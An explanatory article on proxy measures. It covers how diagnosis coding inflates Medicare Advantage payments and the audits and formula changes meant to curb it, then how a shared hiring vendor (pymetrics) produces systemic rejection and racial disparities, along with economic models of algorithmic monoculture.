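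### What one diagnosis is worth

The government pays the insurer a fixed amount for each member, however much care that member uses:

payment = base rate × risk score

The base rate depends on the insurer's bid, which is its estimate of the cost of covering an average member, and on a benchmark that the law sets for each county. Nearly every insurer bids below the benchmark and receives a share of the difference, usually 65% or 70%, as a "rebate". Insurers spend most of the rebate on extra benefits, such as lower premiums or eye care.

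The risk score is a member's expected cost relative to the average person in traditional Medicare. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the agency that runs the programme, calculates it from details such as age and sex, and from diagnoses recorded in the previous year. The true objective is to pay more for sicker people, so that insurers have no reason to avoid them. The proxy for sickness is the set of diagnosis codes the insurer submits. Each code must come from a hospital visit or a consultation with a health professional, and the patient's medical record must support it.

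MedPAC gives an example using average spending and the 2022 formula. For an 80-year-old man who does not qualify for Medicaid, the programme for people on low incomes, the insurer received $6,726 a year based on his personal details. A code for diabetes without complications added $1,284, for a total of $8,010. If the insurer also recorded vascular disease, it received another $3,620, which raised the total by 45% to $11,630, whether or not he received any more care.

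### How the records change

Traditional Medicare mostly pays doctors for the procedures they perform, so they have little reason to list every illness a patient has. Insurers in Medicare Advantage have a strong reason to do so, and they have developed several ways to find more diagnoses.

In a *chart review*, an insurer's staff or contractors search medical records for diagnoses that doctors left off their claims. A *health risk assessment* is a check-up or home visit where a clinician asks about a member's health and records any conditions. Both can be useful, since finding a missed diagnosis may lead to treatment. MedPAC therefore looked for diagnoses that appeared in a chart review or an assessment but in no other record of a doctor or hospital visit that year.

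| | Chart reviews | Health risk assessments |
|---|---|---|
| Conditions identified in 2022 | 33.2 million | 17.1 million |
| Conditions with no other record that year | 9.0 million | 5.7 million |
| Resulting payments in 2023 | $24 billion | $15 billion |

Insurers received about $34 billion for these diagnoses, or 8% of all payments, after allowing for conditions that appeared in both. About 80% of the assessment money came from annual wellness visits and similar check-ups, although home visits have attracted much of the criticism.

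Some insurers also send doctors lists of suspected diagnoses and pay them for each diagnosis they confirm or each form they complete. Others buy the doctors' practices. In a 2025 working paper that MedPAC cites, Meyers and colleagues followed patients whose doctors joined corporate primary care groups. The patients' risk scores rose by 25% within two years and 35% within five. They did not use more care, and a separate risk measure based on their prescriptions did not rise, so it is hard to attribute the higher scores to worsening health.

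An insurer that records fewer diagnoses than its competitors risks losing customers to them. MedPAC describes two insurers that serve identical members, each costing $900 a month. One insurer records more diagnoses, which raises its average risk score from 0.97 to 1.03. Its monthly rebate rises from $15 to $52 per member, so it can offer better benefits and attract its rival's customers. HMP Global Learning Network's *Medicare Advantage Overpayments Persist Despite New Efforts* quotes Scott Sarran, a MedPAC commissioner, as saying that the system creates "irresistible incentives to play the game".

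### How MedPAC measures the effect

*Coding intensity* is the amount by which extra recorded diagnoses raise members' risk scores above what the same people would have in traditional Medicare. Nobody can observe one person in both systems at once, so MedPAC compares two populations. It first divides the average risk score in Medicare Advantage by the average in traditional Medicare. It then does the same with a second score that uses only age, sex, eligibility for Medicaid and whether the person lives in an institution. Dividing the first ratio by the second gives the coding intensity. For continuing members in 2024, the calculation was:

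(1.186 ÷ 1.028) ÷ (1.004 ÷ 1.005) ≈ 1.15

The two populations looked almost the same by age and other personal details, but their diagnoses made Medicare Advantage members look about 15% more expensive. MedPAC's overall figure for 2024 was 14%, which includes new members, whose scores don't depend on diagnoses, and people with kidney failure.

The 2026 figure of about 10% is a projection. MedPAC added 0.7 percentage points a year for continued growth in coding and subtracted 2.9 points a year for a revised formula. CMS cuts most risk scores by 5.9% to compensate, leaving them about 4% too high (1.103 × 0.941 ≈ 1.04).

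Coding is the smaller part of the overpayment that MedPAC estimates for 2026:

| Reason for the difference from traditional Medicare | Amount |
|---|---|
| Favourable selection | +$57 billion |
| Coding intensity remaining after the cut | +$22 billion |
| All other differences | −$3 billion |
| Total | +$76 billion (14%) |

*Favourable selection* means that people who join Medicare Advantage tend to cost less than their risk scores predict. Two people with the same diagnoses can differ in how severe their illness is or how readily they see a doctor, and the formula does not adjust for these differences. MedPAC estimates the effect mainly from what people spent in traditional Medicare before they switched. It finds favourable selection among members with high scores as well as low ones, so insurers are not simply enrolling healthy people. This part of the overpayment comes from misspecification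 in the formula and would remain even if every insurer recorded diagnoses exactly as traditional Medicare does.

These estimates have changed as new data arrived. In March 2025 MedPAC put coding intensity for that year at 16.4%, and a year later it lowered the figure to 12.5%. Slower growth in coding and a larger effect from the revised formula account for most of the change.

### Do insurers record real illness?

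Insurers reply that their records are more complete, and that traditional Medicare misses illnesses its patients have. MedPAC accepts that doctors in traditional Medicare leave out some diagnoses. Its method assumes that people who match on age and the other personal details are equally ill in both systems. If Medicare Advantage members were sicker, the method would overstate coding intensity.

The best test is to measure illness without relying on insurers' codes. Oseran and colleagues did this in 2025 with medical records and laboratory results, in a study that MedPAC summarises. After adjusting for age and sex, they found that diabetes was more common in Medicare Advantage than in traditional Medicare, which supports the insurers' case, but that obesity, high blood pressure, high blood fats and chronic kidney disease were no more common. Yet Kronick and colleagues report that, in the data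 used for payment, obesity appeared 96% more often in Medicare Advantage and moderate (stage 3) kidney disease 56% more often.

Evidence is mixed on how healthy people are before they join Medicare Advantage. The data company Inovalon reported in 2025 that people who chose it had been sicker, but another recent paper by Inovalon researchers found that such people's earlier risk scores had been 10% lower.

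Some codes are wrong. The health department's inspector general examined high-risk diagnoses in at least 30 contracts and found that medical records did not support 70% of them. The error rate was 96% for acute stroke codes that appeared on only one doctor's record, usually because the patient had had a stroke in the past. The inspector general had picked types of diagnosis that were likely to be wrong, so these rates don't apply to codes in general.

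Even accurate records can lead to overpayment, because CMS sets the value of each diagnosis from traditional Medicare's incomplete records. Suppose 100 people cost $5,000 each, and 20 of them have a disease that costs another $3,000 per person. Their care costs $560,000 in total. If doctors in traditional Medicare record the disease in only 10 of the 20, the other 10 raise the average cost of people without the code to $5,333. The formula therefore pays $5,333 for someone without the code and $8,000 for someone with it. An insurer that covers an identical group and correctly records all 20 cases receives 80 × $5,333 + 20 × $8,000, or about $586,700, which is almost 5% more than the care costs.

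So the insurers' defence is stronger against the charge of fraud than against the charge of overpayment. A member benefits if a home visit finds heart failure and a doctor then treats it, but if no doctor or hospital deals with the condition that year, the main result of the extra record is a higher payment.

Insurers' groups also dispute the size of the estimate. AHIP's *CMS Effectively Rebuts MedPAC Estimates on Coding Intensity in Medicare* (2025) argues that CMS rejected MedPAC's figures by keeping its cut at the legal minimum of 5.9%. But CMS has applied the minimum every year since 2014, so this is weak evidence about the size of the gap. Buck (2026), in *Memo*, written for the industry-backed Better Medicare Alliance, cites a stronger challenge, an analysis by CMS's own leaders that estimates coding intensity at only 1.5% to 2%. The disagreement is moderate if that estimate is compared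 with MedPAC's figure after the cut, 4%. If it is compared with the figure before the cut, 10%, it would mean that CMS already takes back too much. *MedPAC chair defends Medicare Advantage overpayment analysis at insurer lobby event* (Pifer Parduhn, 2026) reports that the chair, Amol Navathe, defended the commission's work at an insurers' event in September 2026.

MedPAC cites several independent studies that produced slightly higher estimates than its own. Because these studies used different data and methods, the effect is unlikely to come only from MedPAC's assumptions.

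### The same cut for every insurer

CMS began cutting Medicare Advantage risk scores in 2010, by 3.41%. The minimum cut rose to about 4.9% in 2014 and reached 5.9% in 2018. CMS may cut scores by more than the minimum but never has. MedPAC calculates that the 2026 cut would have to be 9.3% to cancel the average effect of coding.

A larger cut would also increase the losses of insurers that record few diagnoses. Among the ten largest insurers in 2024, coding intensity ranged from about 8% below traditional Medicare to about 20% above it. A uniform cut leaves the most aggressive insurer with much of its gain but takes money from those that record few diagnoses. About 16% of members belonged to organisations that lost money in this way.

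MedPAC has recommended since 2016 that CMS first remove the sources of the difference in coding. CMS would ignore diagnoses found only in health risk assessments and use two years of records, which would catch more of the illnesses that go unrecorded in traditional Medicare. It would then adjust for any remaining gap, possibly with larger cuts for the insurers that code most heavily.

### The revised formula

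Between 2024 and 2026, CMS phased in a new version of the formula, V28. It removed some diagnoses that insurers recorded far more often than traditional Medicare did and limited the value of others. One of the removed diagnoses was angina pectoris, a type of chest pain, which insurers in the heaviest-coding fifth of contracts had recorded 2.5 times as often as traditional Medicare. CMS also gave three levels of diabetes the same value, so an insurer no longer gains by recording a more serious one.

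MedPAC estimates that using only the new formula in 2024 would have cut coding intensity from about 18% to 9%. Coding intensity would have fallen by an average of 23 percentage points at organisations where it had been more than 25%, but by less than two points at those slightly below traditional Medicare. The size of the cut also varied among organisations with similar coding intensity. Three that were between 14.5% and 14.9% under the old formula would have been at 0.5%, 8.6% and 11.8% under the new one.

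Members' benefits have held up so far. Average rebates reached a record $222 a month in 2026 because insurers lowered their bids. Arnold Ventures (2026), a philanthropic organisation that supports tighter payment rules, says insurers absorbed more than three-quarters of the lost revenue.

The improvement may fade as insurers learn which codes now raise their payments. Coding intensity grew faster while CMS was phasing in an earlier revision, which had also removed heavily used diagnoses. MedPAC's projection for 2026 does not explicitly account for a similar response to V28.

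### Audits

CMS can check a sample of diagnoses against medical records and demand repayment for any that the records don't support. For many years this posed little threat to insurers. Audits of 2007 data recovered $13.7 million from 37 contracts, and CMS did not audit data from the next three years.

The amounts were small partly because CMS recovered money only for the members in its sample. In 2023 it adopted a rule that let it apply a sample's error rate to other members of the same contract. If CMS overpaid an average of $500 for each of 200 sampled members, it would recover $100,000 under the old approach, but $50 million if it applied the result to 100,000 similar members.

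The insurer Humana sued over the new rule, which dropped an adjustment CMS had earlier promised. The adjustment was for the looser documentation behind traditional Medicare's claims, which CMS uses to set the formula's values. In September 2025 a federal court in Texas struck down the rule because CMS had not followed the proper procedure for making it, and CMS appealed. CMS had announced in May 2025 that it would audit every contract, but the ruling left unclear how much it could recover.

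On 16 November 2026 CMS proposed changes to the audits, which it estimates could recover about $9 billion for each year of payments. The public can comment until 19 January 2027, according to EconoTimes' *CMS Adds Medicare Advantage Audit Changes to Sweeping Healthcare Proposal* (2026).

Other enforcement has continued. In September 2026 the inspector general reported almost $180 million in overpayments over two years to one Humana plan and one UnitedHealthcare plan (Pifer Parduhn, 2026, *Federal watchdog accuses Humana, UnitedHealthcare Medicare Advantage plans of upcoding*). The Villages Health, a bankrupt Florida medical company, agreed to a $541.5 million settlement over allegations that it knowingly submitted false codes (Rettino, 2026, *The Villages’ Medicare Advantage Saga Now Has a $541 Million Bill*).

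Audits can remove false diagnoses, but they cannot correct the overpayment in the example of the 100 people, where every code would pass.

### One formula in every county

Benchmarks vary by county, but a diagnosis adds the same amount to the risk score of similar members everywhere, so a technique that an insurer develops in Florida also works in Ohio. UnitedHealth has about 10 million Medicare Advantage members. Among the 20 most common conditions, each additional one brings in an average of about $3,400 a year. Finding one more in just 1% of those members would therefore be worth roughly $340 million a year, which would pay for a lot of software and many chart reviewers. Some insurers and their contractors already use artificial intelligence to pick the charts most likely to raise revenue. It is less clear whether one shared target attracts more gaming in total than many different ones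 would.

The same uniformity helps the government. All 164 organisations in the programme submit codes for the same score, so MedPAC can compare the organisations and see which diagnoses look inflated. When CMS removed angina from the formula, recording it no longer raised payments in any county, and no local office had to detect the practice.

In 2027, CMS will also stop counting diagnoses from "unlinked" chart reviews, which don't identify the visit where a doctor made the diagnosis. It will make an exception for people who change insurers. AHIP (2026) supported limits on these records but warned that the year's combined changes would leave the programme underfunded. Brookings (2026) cautioned that insurers might recapture most of the lost diagnoses in other ways.

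A national formula also concentrates opposition to changing it. CMS proposed updating the formula again for 2027, using 2023 diagnoses and 2024 spending, and raising payments by an average of only 0.09%. It received a record of nearly 47,000 comments, according to Becker's *CMS hikes Medicare Advantage rate 2.48% for 2027*. In April 2026, CMS raised the increase to 2.48% and dropped the update, so the values in the 2027 formula will still come from 2018 diagnoses and 2019 spending.

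## One hiring vendor, 156 employers

Unlike Medicare Advantage, where the US government decides how every insurer is paid, hiring in the US has no central decision-maker. But many employers buy their software for screening job applicants from the same few companies. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) reports that in May 2023 more than 60% of the Fortune 100, the country's largest companies by revenue, used algorithms from the vendor HireVue.

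Someone who is rejected for one job can usually apply for another, but this helps less if the next employer's software judges people in the same way. Bommasani and colleagues tested for this with records from the vendor pymetrics. The records covered 4,197,168 applications from 3,372,132 people to 1,746 positions at 156 employers between December 2018 and December 2022. The vendor could remove confidential company information from the paper but could not veto its findings.

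### How pymetrics builds a model

Applicants play 12 or 16 short online games, which pymetrics uses to measure traits such as risk-taking, processing speed, trust and planning. In one game, they pop balloons. Twelve of the games are the same for every position. The vendor stores each applicant's results and reuses them for any other pymetrics job they apply for in the next 330 days.

It then builds a model for each client:

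1. The employer chooses at least 50 people who currently do the job, and pymetrics takes their game results as examples of a good match.
2. For contrast, pymetrics takes random profiles from its own database.
3. It trains a model to tell the two groups apart.
4. The model gives each applicant a score from 0 to 1. A score above 0.5 means "recommend", and a score below 0.5 means "do not recommend".

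The employer's true objective is to find people who will do the job well, and its proxy is resemblance to people it has already hired. This works if current staff are good at the job and the games measure what makes them good at it. But the model may also learn traits that staff share for other reasons, such as the tastes of the manager who hired them. The examples of a good match leave out anyone who would have done well but was never hired.

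The models turned down 41.8% of applications on average. Bommasani and colleagues count these as rejections because the average position attracted 2,404 applications, too many for staff to read. They could not see whom the employers hired.

### Measuring systemic rejection

*Systemic rejection* means that a person gets a negative result from every position they apply to. This will happen to some people by chance even if employers decide independently, so the researchers needed a baseline.

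Suppose 1,000 people apply to the same three employers, which reject 50%, 40% and 30% of them. If the decisions are independent, the share rejected by all three is 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.3 = 6%, or 60 people. If the employers tend to reject the same people, the share can be as high as 30%, or 300 people. Each employer rejects the same number of applicants in both cases, so no employer could detect the difference from its own records.

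In the real data people applied to different positions, so the researchers repeated this multiplication for each applicant and averaged the results:

baseline = average over applicants of ∏ (1 − sⱼ)

Here sⱼ is the share of applications that position j's model recommends, and the product covers the positions that the applicant tried.

The rate of systemic rejection was higher than the baseline at every number of applications. Of the people who applied to four positions, 10% got no recommendation, as did 4% of those who applied to ten. As a rough comparison, if every position turned down between 42% and 50% of applicants and the decisions were independent, 3% to 6% of people would get no recommendation after four applications, and at most 0.1% after ten.

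Only 522 people applied to exactly ten positions, so the 4% figure represents about 21 people, though fewer than one would be expected if outcomes were independent. The figure for four applications is more reliable because it covers 35,712 people, about 3,600 of whom got no recommendation. Most applicants (84%) applied to just one pymetrics position, so they had no outcomes to compare across positions.

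The researchers found 42 models in use at more than one company. Anyone rejected by one of these models at one company would also be rejected at any other company that used it, but very few people applied to two companies that shared a model. Usually the models were different but used the same stored game results, so someone who played badly because of a noisy room could carry those results into every application for the next 330 days.

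### If everyone applied more widely

Because the models always give the same score for the same game results, the researchers could also find out what would have happened if people had applied elsewhere. They asked pymetrics to score 1,000 randomly chosen applicants with 495 models and got results for 939 of them.

In the first test, every applicant got a recommendation from at least 52 models, or about 11%, so pymetrics had not shut anyone out completely. But nobody applies for every job, so the researchers ran a second test in which each person applied only to models linked to their real choices. If you applied for job A, and someone else applied for both A and B, then B's model was on your list. Each list had 145 models on average, compared with the 1.23 that had actually assessed each person.

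The researchers then drew models at random from each person's list. It took 25 applications to bring the rate of systemic rejection below 0.1%, compared with 10 if the decisions had been independent. Only 19 people in the full data had applied to 20 or more pymetrics positions. A recommendation only gets an applicant into the group that a recruiter considers, so getting an interview could take even more applications.

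These results are compatible because applicants' chances differ so much. If only 52 of the 495 models would recommend an applicant, that applicant has a 33% chance of getting no recommendation from ten models picked at random, and a 6% chance with 25. If half the models would recommend an applicant, the chance of getting no recommendation from ten is only 0.1%.

This test was possible because all 156 employers used the same vendor. If each had used its own screening process, nobody could have tracked an applicant across employers, let alone calculated how applicants would have fared at employers where they never applied.

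### Racial differences hidden by averages

American regulators use a "four-fifths rule" to identify hiring practices that may discriminate. They compare each group's selection rate with that of the group selected most often. A ratio below 0.8 counts as *adverse impact* if the difference is also statistically significant.

Across all positions together, pymetrics passes this test. It recommended 58.3% of applications from White applicants and 52.5% of those from Black applicants, a ratio of 0.90. Researchers from pymetrics had earlier published a similar result. But American guidelines apply the rule to each job separately, and Bommasani and colleagues found a different picture when they did the same:

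| | Black applicants | Asian applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Positions with adverse impact | 82 of 772 (10.6%) | 47 of 883 (5.3%) |
| Share of the group's applications that went to those positions | 25.9% | 14.7% |
| Share of the group's applicants who applied to at least one | 30.7% | 18.5% |
| Additional recommendations if selected at the top group's rate | 11,513 | 29,320 |

These counts include a correction for false alarms from testing hundreds of positions. Without the correction, the share of positions with adverse impact against Black applicants rises to 17.6%.

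Averaging across jobs can hide such differences when they favour different groups. Suppose equal numbers of people from groups A and B apply for a warehouse job and a finance job. The warehouse model recommends 70% of group A and 50% of group B, while the finance model recommends 40% of group A and 60% of group B. Each group has an overall rate of 55%, but the ratio of the lower rate to the higher is 0.71 for the warehouse job and 0.67 for the finance job, so both fail the test.

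The games don't ask about race, and pymetrics tries to remove bias from each model. In Smith's *Q&A* (2026), study co-author Sarah Bana guesses that behaviour in the games acts as a stand-in for race. Popping balloons is meant to reveal tolerance of risk, for example, but risk may look very different to a person living in poverty. She adds that employers' current staff, who serve as the models' examples, probably aren't very diverse. The study has no causal evidence for either explanation.

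About 60% of applicants did not state their race. The researchers think they undercounted adverse impact as a result, partly because they had to leave out positions where fewer than 30 applicants stated theirs. Many applicants lived in other countries, where the US four-fifths rule has no legal force. Even in the United States, adverse impact can prompt an investigation but does not prove that an employer broke the law.

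Auditors could still miss the problem. New York City requires bias audits of hiring algorithms, but the worked example in its guidance appears to merge data from different positions and employers. Bommasani and colleagues recommend auditing each position separately.

### Is the shared vendor to blame?

To find out whether systemic rejection is normally this common, Bommasani and colleagues used an experiment from *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers* (Kline, Rose and Walters, 2022). The three economists sent more than 83,000 fictitious applications to entry-level jobs at 108 large American companies, and 24% of the applications led to contact from an employer within 30 days. Few CVs went unchanged to more than one job, so Bommasani and colleagues treated applications as coming from one person if they matched on name, race, gender, age group and a few other details.

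In this data, systemic rejection means that no employer made contact:

| Applications | Fictitious applicants | Baseline | No contact from any employer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3,105 | 57.7% | 58.2% |
| 4 | 318 | 33.3% | 28.9% |
| 10 | 124 | 6.4% | 3.2% |
| 15 | 375 | 1.6% | 1.9% |
| 20 | 218 | 0.4% | 0.5% |

The results fit the baseline well, with no significant difference (p = 0.69). Bommasani and colleagues suggest that the extra rejections at pymetrics may therefore be distinctive to centralised screening.

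The comparison is weaker than it looks, because the fictitious applicants were designed to be about equally appealing. They differed in characteristics such as race and gender, but these had small effects. For example, a distinctively Black name lowered the chance of contact by 2.1 percentage points. With no strong or weak candidates in the experiment, employers had little reason to favour the same applicants.

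Real applicants differ, and independent employers will often agree about them. Suppose half the applicants are strong and half weak. Each employer judges independently and rejects strong applicants 10% of the time and weak ones 70% of the time, for an average of 40%. After four applications, the baseline is 2.6%, but the actual rate of systemic rejection is 12%. After ten, the rates are 0.01% and 1.4%. Large gaps like those at pymetrics can therefore appear without a shared vendor.

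Real people also stop applying when they find work, which raises the share of repeat applicants who are rejected every time. Suppose two employers each reject half their applicants independently, and half of those accepted by the first employer take a job and stop looking. Of 1,000 people, 750 apply to the second employer and 250 are rejected by both. That is 33% of those who applied twice, compared with a baseline of 25%. Fictitious applicants never find work, so this effect is absent from the comparison data. The effect can't explain the simulation's result, because the researchers picked the applicants in the simulation at random and chose how many applications each would make.

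The datasets differ in other ways too. The pymetrics positions ranged from entry level to director and drew applicants from around the world. Some of the 108 companies may also have used screening algorithms, probably from various vendors.

An earlier paper by the same team, *Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes* (Toups, Bommasani and colleagues, 2023), gives another reason for caution. It applied the same baseline to commercial systems that recognise speech, facial expressions and the sentiment of text, comparing systems from three companies on each of 11 datasets. In a test of recognising spoken digits, the systems from Microsoft, IBM and Google had error rates of 21.7%, 25.9% and 47.2%. If their errors were independent, all three would have failed on 2.7% of the recordings, but they all failed on 12.9%. All 11 datasets had more shared failures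 than the baseline predicted, even though the three systems came from different vendors.

Human decisions can be more correlated than those made by software. Toups and colleagues also compared two dermatologists with two AI models on 656 images of skin lesions, and the dermatologists' results were further from the baseline. An excess over the baseline shows that decisions are correlated, but it doesn't identify the cause.

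### The dispute over baselines

Toups and colleagues considered a baseline that allows for some cases being harder than others, but decided against it because a case that is hard for one kind of model may be easy for another, or for a person. They also point out that being failed by every system has the same consequences whatever the reason.

Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, show how much depends on that choice. They examined how often language models gave correct answers to multiple-choice questions. One of their datasets had 72 models and 14,042 questions, and the other had 451 models and 11,994 questions. They used a method from educational testing called *item response theory*, in which the chance that model j gets item i right is

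P(correct) = Φ(aᵢθⱼ + dᵢ)

Here θⱼ is the model's ability, dᵢ is how easy the item is, and aᵢ is how sharply the item separates strong models from weak ones. The function Φ turns the total into a probability. Any correlation left after fitting this equation counts as excess agreement.

Many models looked strongly correlated when the baseline accounted only for differences in their ability. When it also accounted for question difficulty, the correlations shrank considerably and some became slightly negative. This suggests that much of the apparent monoculture could come from the same questions being easy or hard for different models.

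But a second experiment showed that this adjustment can hide a real monoculture. Jo and colleagues trained 57 models to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. Forty were random forests, which combine many decision trees and tend to make similar mistakes. When the researchers analysed the random forests alone, the excess agreement almost vanished, because the method classed any case the forests all got wrong as a hard case. The shared mistakes became visible only after they added other kinds of models. The researchers also proved that a flexible enough baseline can account for any pattern of agreement.

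The same problem would affect an attempt to adjust the pymetrics results. A statistician could estimate how suitable each applicant is from the scores of several hundred pymetrics models. But if those models share a quirk, the applicants it affects will look unsuitable. Telling them apart from applicants who really are unsuitable would require judgements of the same people by other vendors or by experienced recruiters.

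Jo and colleagues advise researchers to justify their baseline in advance, try several reasonable ones and investigate any disagreement between them. For the pymetrics data, the choice of baseline also depends on what the researcher wants to measure. A baseline of independence is reasonable for measuring how much harder correlated decisions make a job search, but poor for measuring how much of that difficulty comes from employers sharing a vendor.

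Gorecki and Hardt (2025), in *Monoculture or Multiplicity*, looked for systematic exclusion among language models, which employers and other institutions may increasingly use for such decisions. They tested 50 models on six prediction tasks, with four versions of the prompt. The models resembled one another, but it was rare for a person to have no way around a bad result. Rewording the prompt produced some variety even from a single model. This suggests that similar models need not shut people out completely, as the pymetrics simulation also found, although neither result covers every kind of hiring software.

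### Do the scores predict good work?

Whether systemic rejection at pymetrics is a mistake depends partly on how capable the rejected applicants were. Bommasani and colleagues had no independent measure of applicants' ability and no record of how well anyone performed after being hired. Some of the 21 people who failed at all ten positions may have been unsuited to every one, while others may have been capable but played the games differently from the employers' current staff.

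To test the proxy against the true objective, an employer could let a random group of applicants past the algorithm and see how they fare, as Bana advises in Smith's interview. She suggests repeating this regularly, since the work probably changes faster than the algorithm does. The employer has to spend time on people the algorithm would have rejected, and learns most if it hires some of them.

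## Is a shared algorithm worse than many different ones?

The pymetrics records can't show whether the 156 employers would have hired better people if each had judged applicants independently, because nobody observed that alternative. Researchers have studied the question mainly with mathematical models, in which they can compare both ways of hiring on the same applicants.

### Two firms and one ranking

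In *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) imagine two firms that each want to hire one person. Each firm can have its own recruiter rank the candidates or buy a ranking from a vendor. The vendor's algorithm is more accurate than either recruiter, but it gives both firms the same ranking. The firms hire in random order, and each takes the highest-ranked candidate still available.

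Suppose there are three candidates, one good and two equally poor. The chances of each position for the good candidate are:

| | First | Second | Last |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each recruiter's ranking | 60% | 20% | 20% |
| The algorithm's ranking | 70% | 15% | 15% |

If both firms buy the algorithm's ranking, they hire its top two candidates. They miss the good candidate only when the algorithm ranks that person last, which happens 15% of the time.

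If each firm relies on its own recruiter, the firm that hires first misses the good candidate 40% of the time. When that happens, the second firm chooses between the good candidate and the remaining poor one, and hires the poor one 30% of the time. This 30% consists of the 20% of cases where its recruiter ranked the good candidate last, plus half of the 20% where the good candidate came second, because in the other half the first firm has already hired the person ranked above. Both firms therefore miss the good candidate only 0.4 × 0.3 = 12% of the time.

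The two recruiters therefore find the good candidate in 88% of cases, and the better algorithm, used twice, in 85%. Yet each firm still has a reason to buy the algorithm, as its own chance of hiring the good candidate shows:

| | Rival uses its recruiter | Rival uses the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Firm uses its recruiter | 44% | 40.5% |
| Firm uses the algorithm | 50.5% | 42.5% |

A firm gains by choosing the algorithm whatever its rival does, but when both choose it, each has a 42.5% chance instead of 44%. Kleinberg and Raghavan compare this to Braess's paradox, in which a new road slows everyone down when all drivers pick their own best route.

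Their theorem says that for any level of recruiter accuracy, there is some more accurate algorithm that produces this trap, provided two conditions hold. One is that a firm hiring second does better if the firm before it used a less accurate ranking. The other is

E[π₁ − π₂ | π₁ ≠ σ₁] > 0

Here π₁ and π₂ are the true values of the top two candidates in one ranking, and σ₁ is the value of the top candidate in another, independent ranking of equal accuracy. In words, when two rankings disagree about who is best, each ranking's top choice is on average better than its second choice. If so, a hiring committee with two posts to fill should hire its first choice and rank the remaining candidates afresh the next day, instead of taking the second name on the original list.

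These conditions hold in some standard models of ranking errors but not in all. In the common Plackett–Luce model, sharing a ranking makes no difference. In another model, with 15 candidates, a firm hiring second does better by copying its rival's ranking than by using an equally accurate one of its own. The losses are also small in the examples Kleinberg and Raghavan calculate, about 4% in one with three candidates and a drop from 0.552 to 0.551 per firm in one with three firms. An algorithm that is accurate enough does better than separate ones even when every firm shares it. In the example above, it would only have to put the good candidate last less than 12% of the time.

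*Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos, 2026) proves that if firms choose freely among any number of shared and private rankings, and none can gain by switching, their hires are worth at least half as much as the best possible hires. The proof has two cases, based on the people whom the firms would hire under the best arrangement. If at least half of these people's total value lies in those whom other firms have already hired, the actual hires are worth at least half of the best. Otherwise, more than half lies in people who are still available, and firms could get hires at least that good by switching rankings. Since no firm gains by switching, their actual hires must already be worth that much.

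The result assumes that no candidate has negative value and that each ranking is at least as likely to put any two candidates in the right order as in the wrong one. If the rankings are strongly biased, the loss has no limit. The proof also assumes that every firm is free to switch, so it does not cover a score that a government imposes on all its offices.

### Many firms

With more firms, separate judgements can have a much larger advantage. *Monoculture in Matching Markets* (Peng and Garg, 2023) models a market where all firms would agree on the best applicants if they could see each applicant's true value, but they estimate it with some error. Firms all make the same error under monoculture, while each makes its own under polyculture. Firms make offers to everyone who scores above a cut-off, applicants accept the offer they like best, and the cut-off settles at the level that fills all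 the jobs.

The table applies their equations to 25 firms that together have enough jobs for half the applicants. True values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and errors evenly between −0.5 and 0.5. Applicants' preferences among the firms are random.

| Applicant's true percentile | Gets a job, shared score | Gets a job, separate scores | Gets first-choice job, separate scores |
|---|---|---|---|
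| 25th | 25% | 0% | 0% |
| 50th | 50% | 63% | 4% |
| 75th | 75% | nearly 100% | 29% |
| 90th | 90% | nearly 100% | 44% |

Separate scores identify the better applicants almost perfectly, even though each score is crude. An applicant with 25 scores needs only one above the cut-off, so the cut-off rises from 0.50 to 0.96. The most favourable of the 25 errors is close to 0.5 for nearly everyone, so each person's best score is roughly their true value plus 0.5. Peng and Garg prove that as the number of firms grows, the market hires only the best applicants.

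That proof requires the errors to have a tail thinner than exponential. Hedden and Raghavan (2026) note in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, citing later work by Peng and Garg, that the result reverses when the errors are heavy-tailed. An applicant's best score then mostly reflects one very large error, and in the limit the market does no better than a lottery. The same thing happened to the ministry that searched a million clinic sites with power-law errors.

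Both models also assume that separate evaluators make independent errors. Hedden and Raghavan point out that human recruiters tend to overrate attractive people and underrate those with foreign accents, and that different vendors often train their algorithms on overlapping data. The more these errors overlap, the less firms gain from judging separately.

Applicants have their own reasons to prefer either system. In the example, everyone who gets a job under the shared score gets their first choice, because a score high enough for one firm is high enough for all of them. With separate scores, only 29% of those who get a job get their first choice. A person at the 75th percentile therefore faces a choice between near-certain employment under separate scores and a better chance of the job they want most under the shared score.

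Separate scores also help people who apply more often, since each application is another chance of a lucky error. Under a shared score, extra applications don't help. This difference matters where applying costs money, because richer people can afford more applications. Peng and Garg cite figures from the Common App, an American college application service, showing that students who sent 15 or more applications were 2.5 times as likely to have attended a private high school.

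### Does sharing shut more people out?

The most prominent objection to monoculture is that it can exclude the same person everywhere. The philosopher Kathleen Creel has developed this objection with co-authors including Deborah Hellman. *Picking on the Same Person* (Bommasani, Creel and colleagues, 2022) calls the pattern *outcome homogenization* and argues that different systems can also produce it when they share data or components.

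Hedden and Raghavan (who also co-wrote the two-firm theorem) reply that a shared algorithm doesn't change the number of jobs. If two firms hire one person each from three candidates, one candidate goes without, however the firms rank them. Suppose nothing is known about the rankings, so that every order is equally likely. Candidate C comes last in two of the six possible shared rankings and gets no job in 12 of the 36 possible pairs of separate rankings, so C's chance of going without is one third either way.

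Separate algorithms don't necessarily protect minority groups, even though 90 algorithms are less likely to share a bias than one algorithm is to have it. People can miss out under separate rankings without coming last in any of them. If each firm hires one person and has a different first choice, someone whom every firm ranks second gets no job. Which arrangement is more likely to exclude a whole group depends on the biases involved. If every available algorithm puts some group at the bottom, a shared one is certain to exclude whichever group it ranks last, while separate ones might not exclude any. If no algorithm is that biased, a shared one can't exclude a whole group, but an unlucky combination of separate ones still might.

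Different algorithms can also exclude the same person year after year. Suppose two firms each hire one of three people. One firm ranks them A, B, C and the other ranks them C, B, A, so B gets no job. If both firms reverse their rankings the next year, B still gets no job. If the firms had shared a ranking, reversing it would have left out someone else.

The reply is correct about how many people go without a job, but a shared score can still change who they are. In Peng and Garg's model, a quarter of applicants at the 75th percentile get no job under a shared score, while a quarter of those at the 25th percentile get one. A good applicant who loses a job to a weaker one because of an error has reason to complain, even if total employment stays the same.

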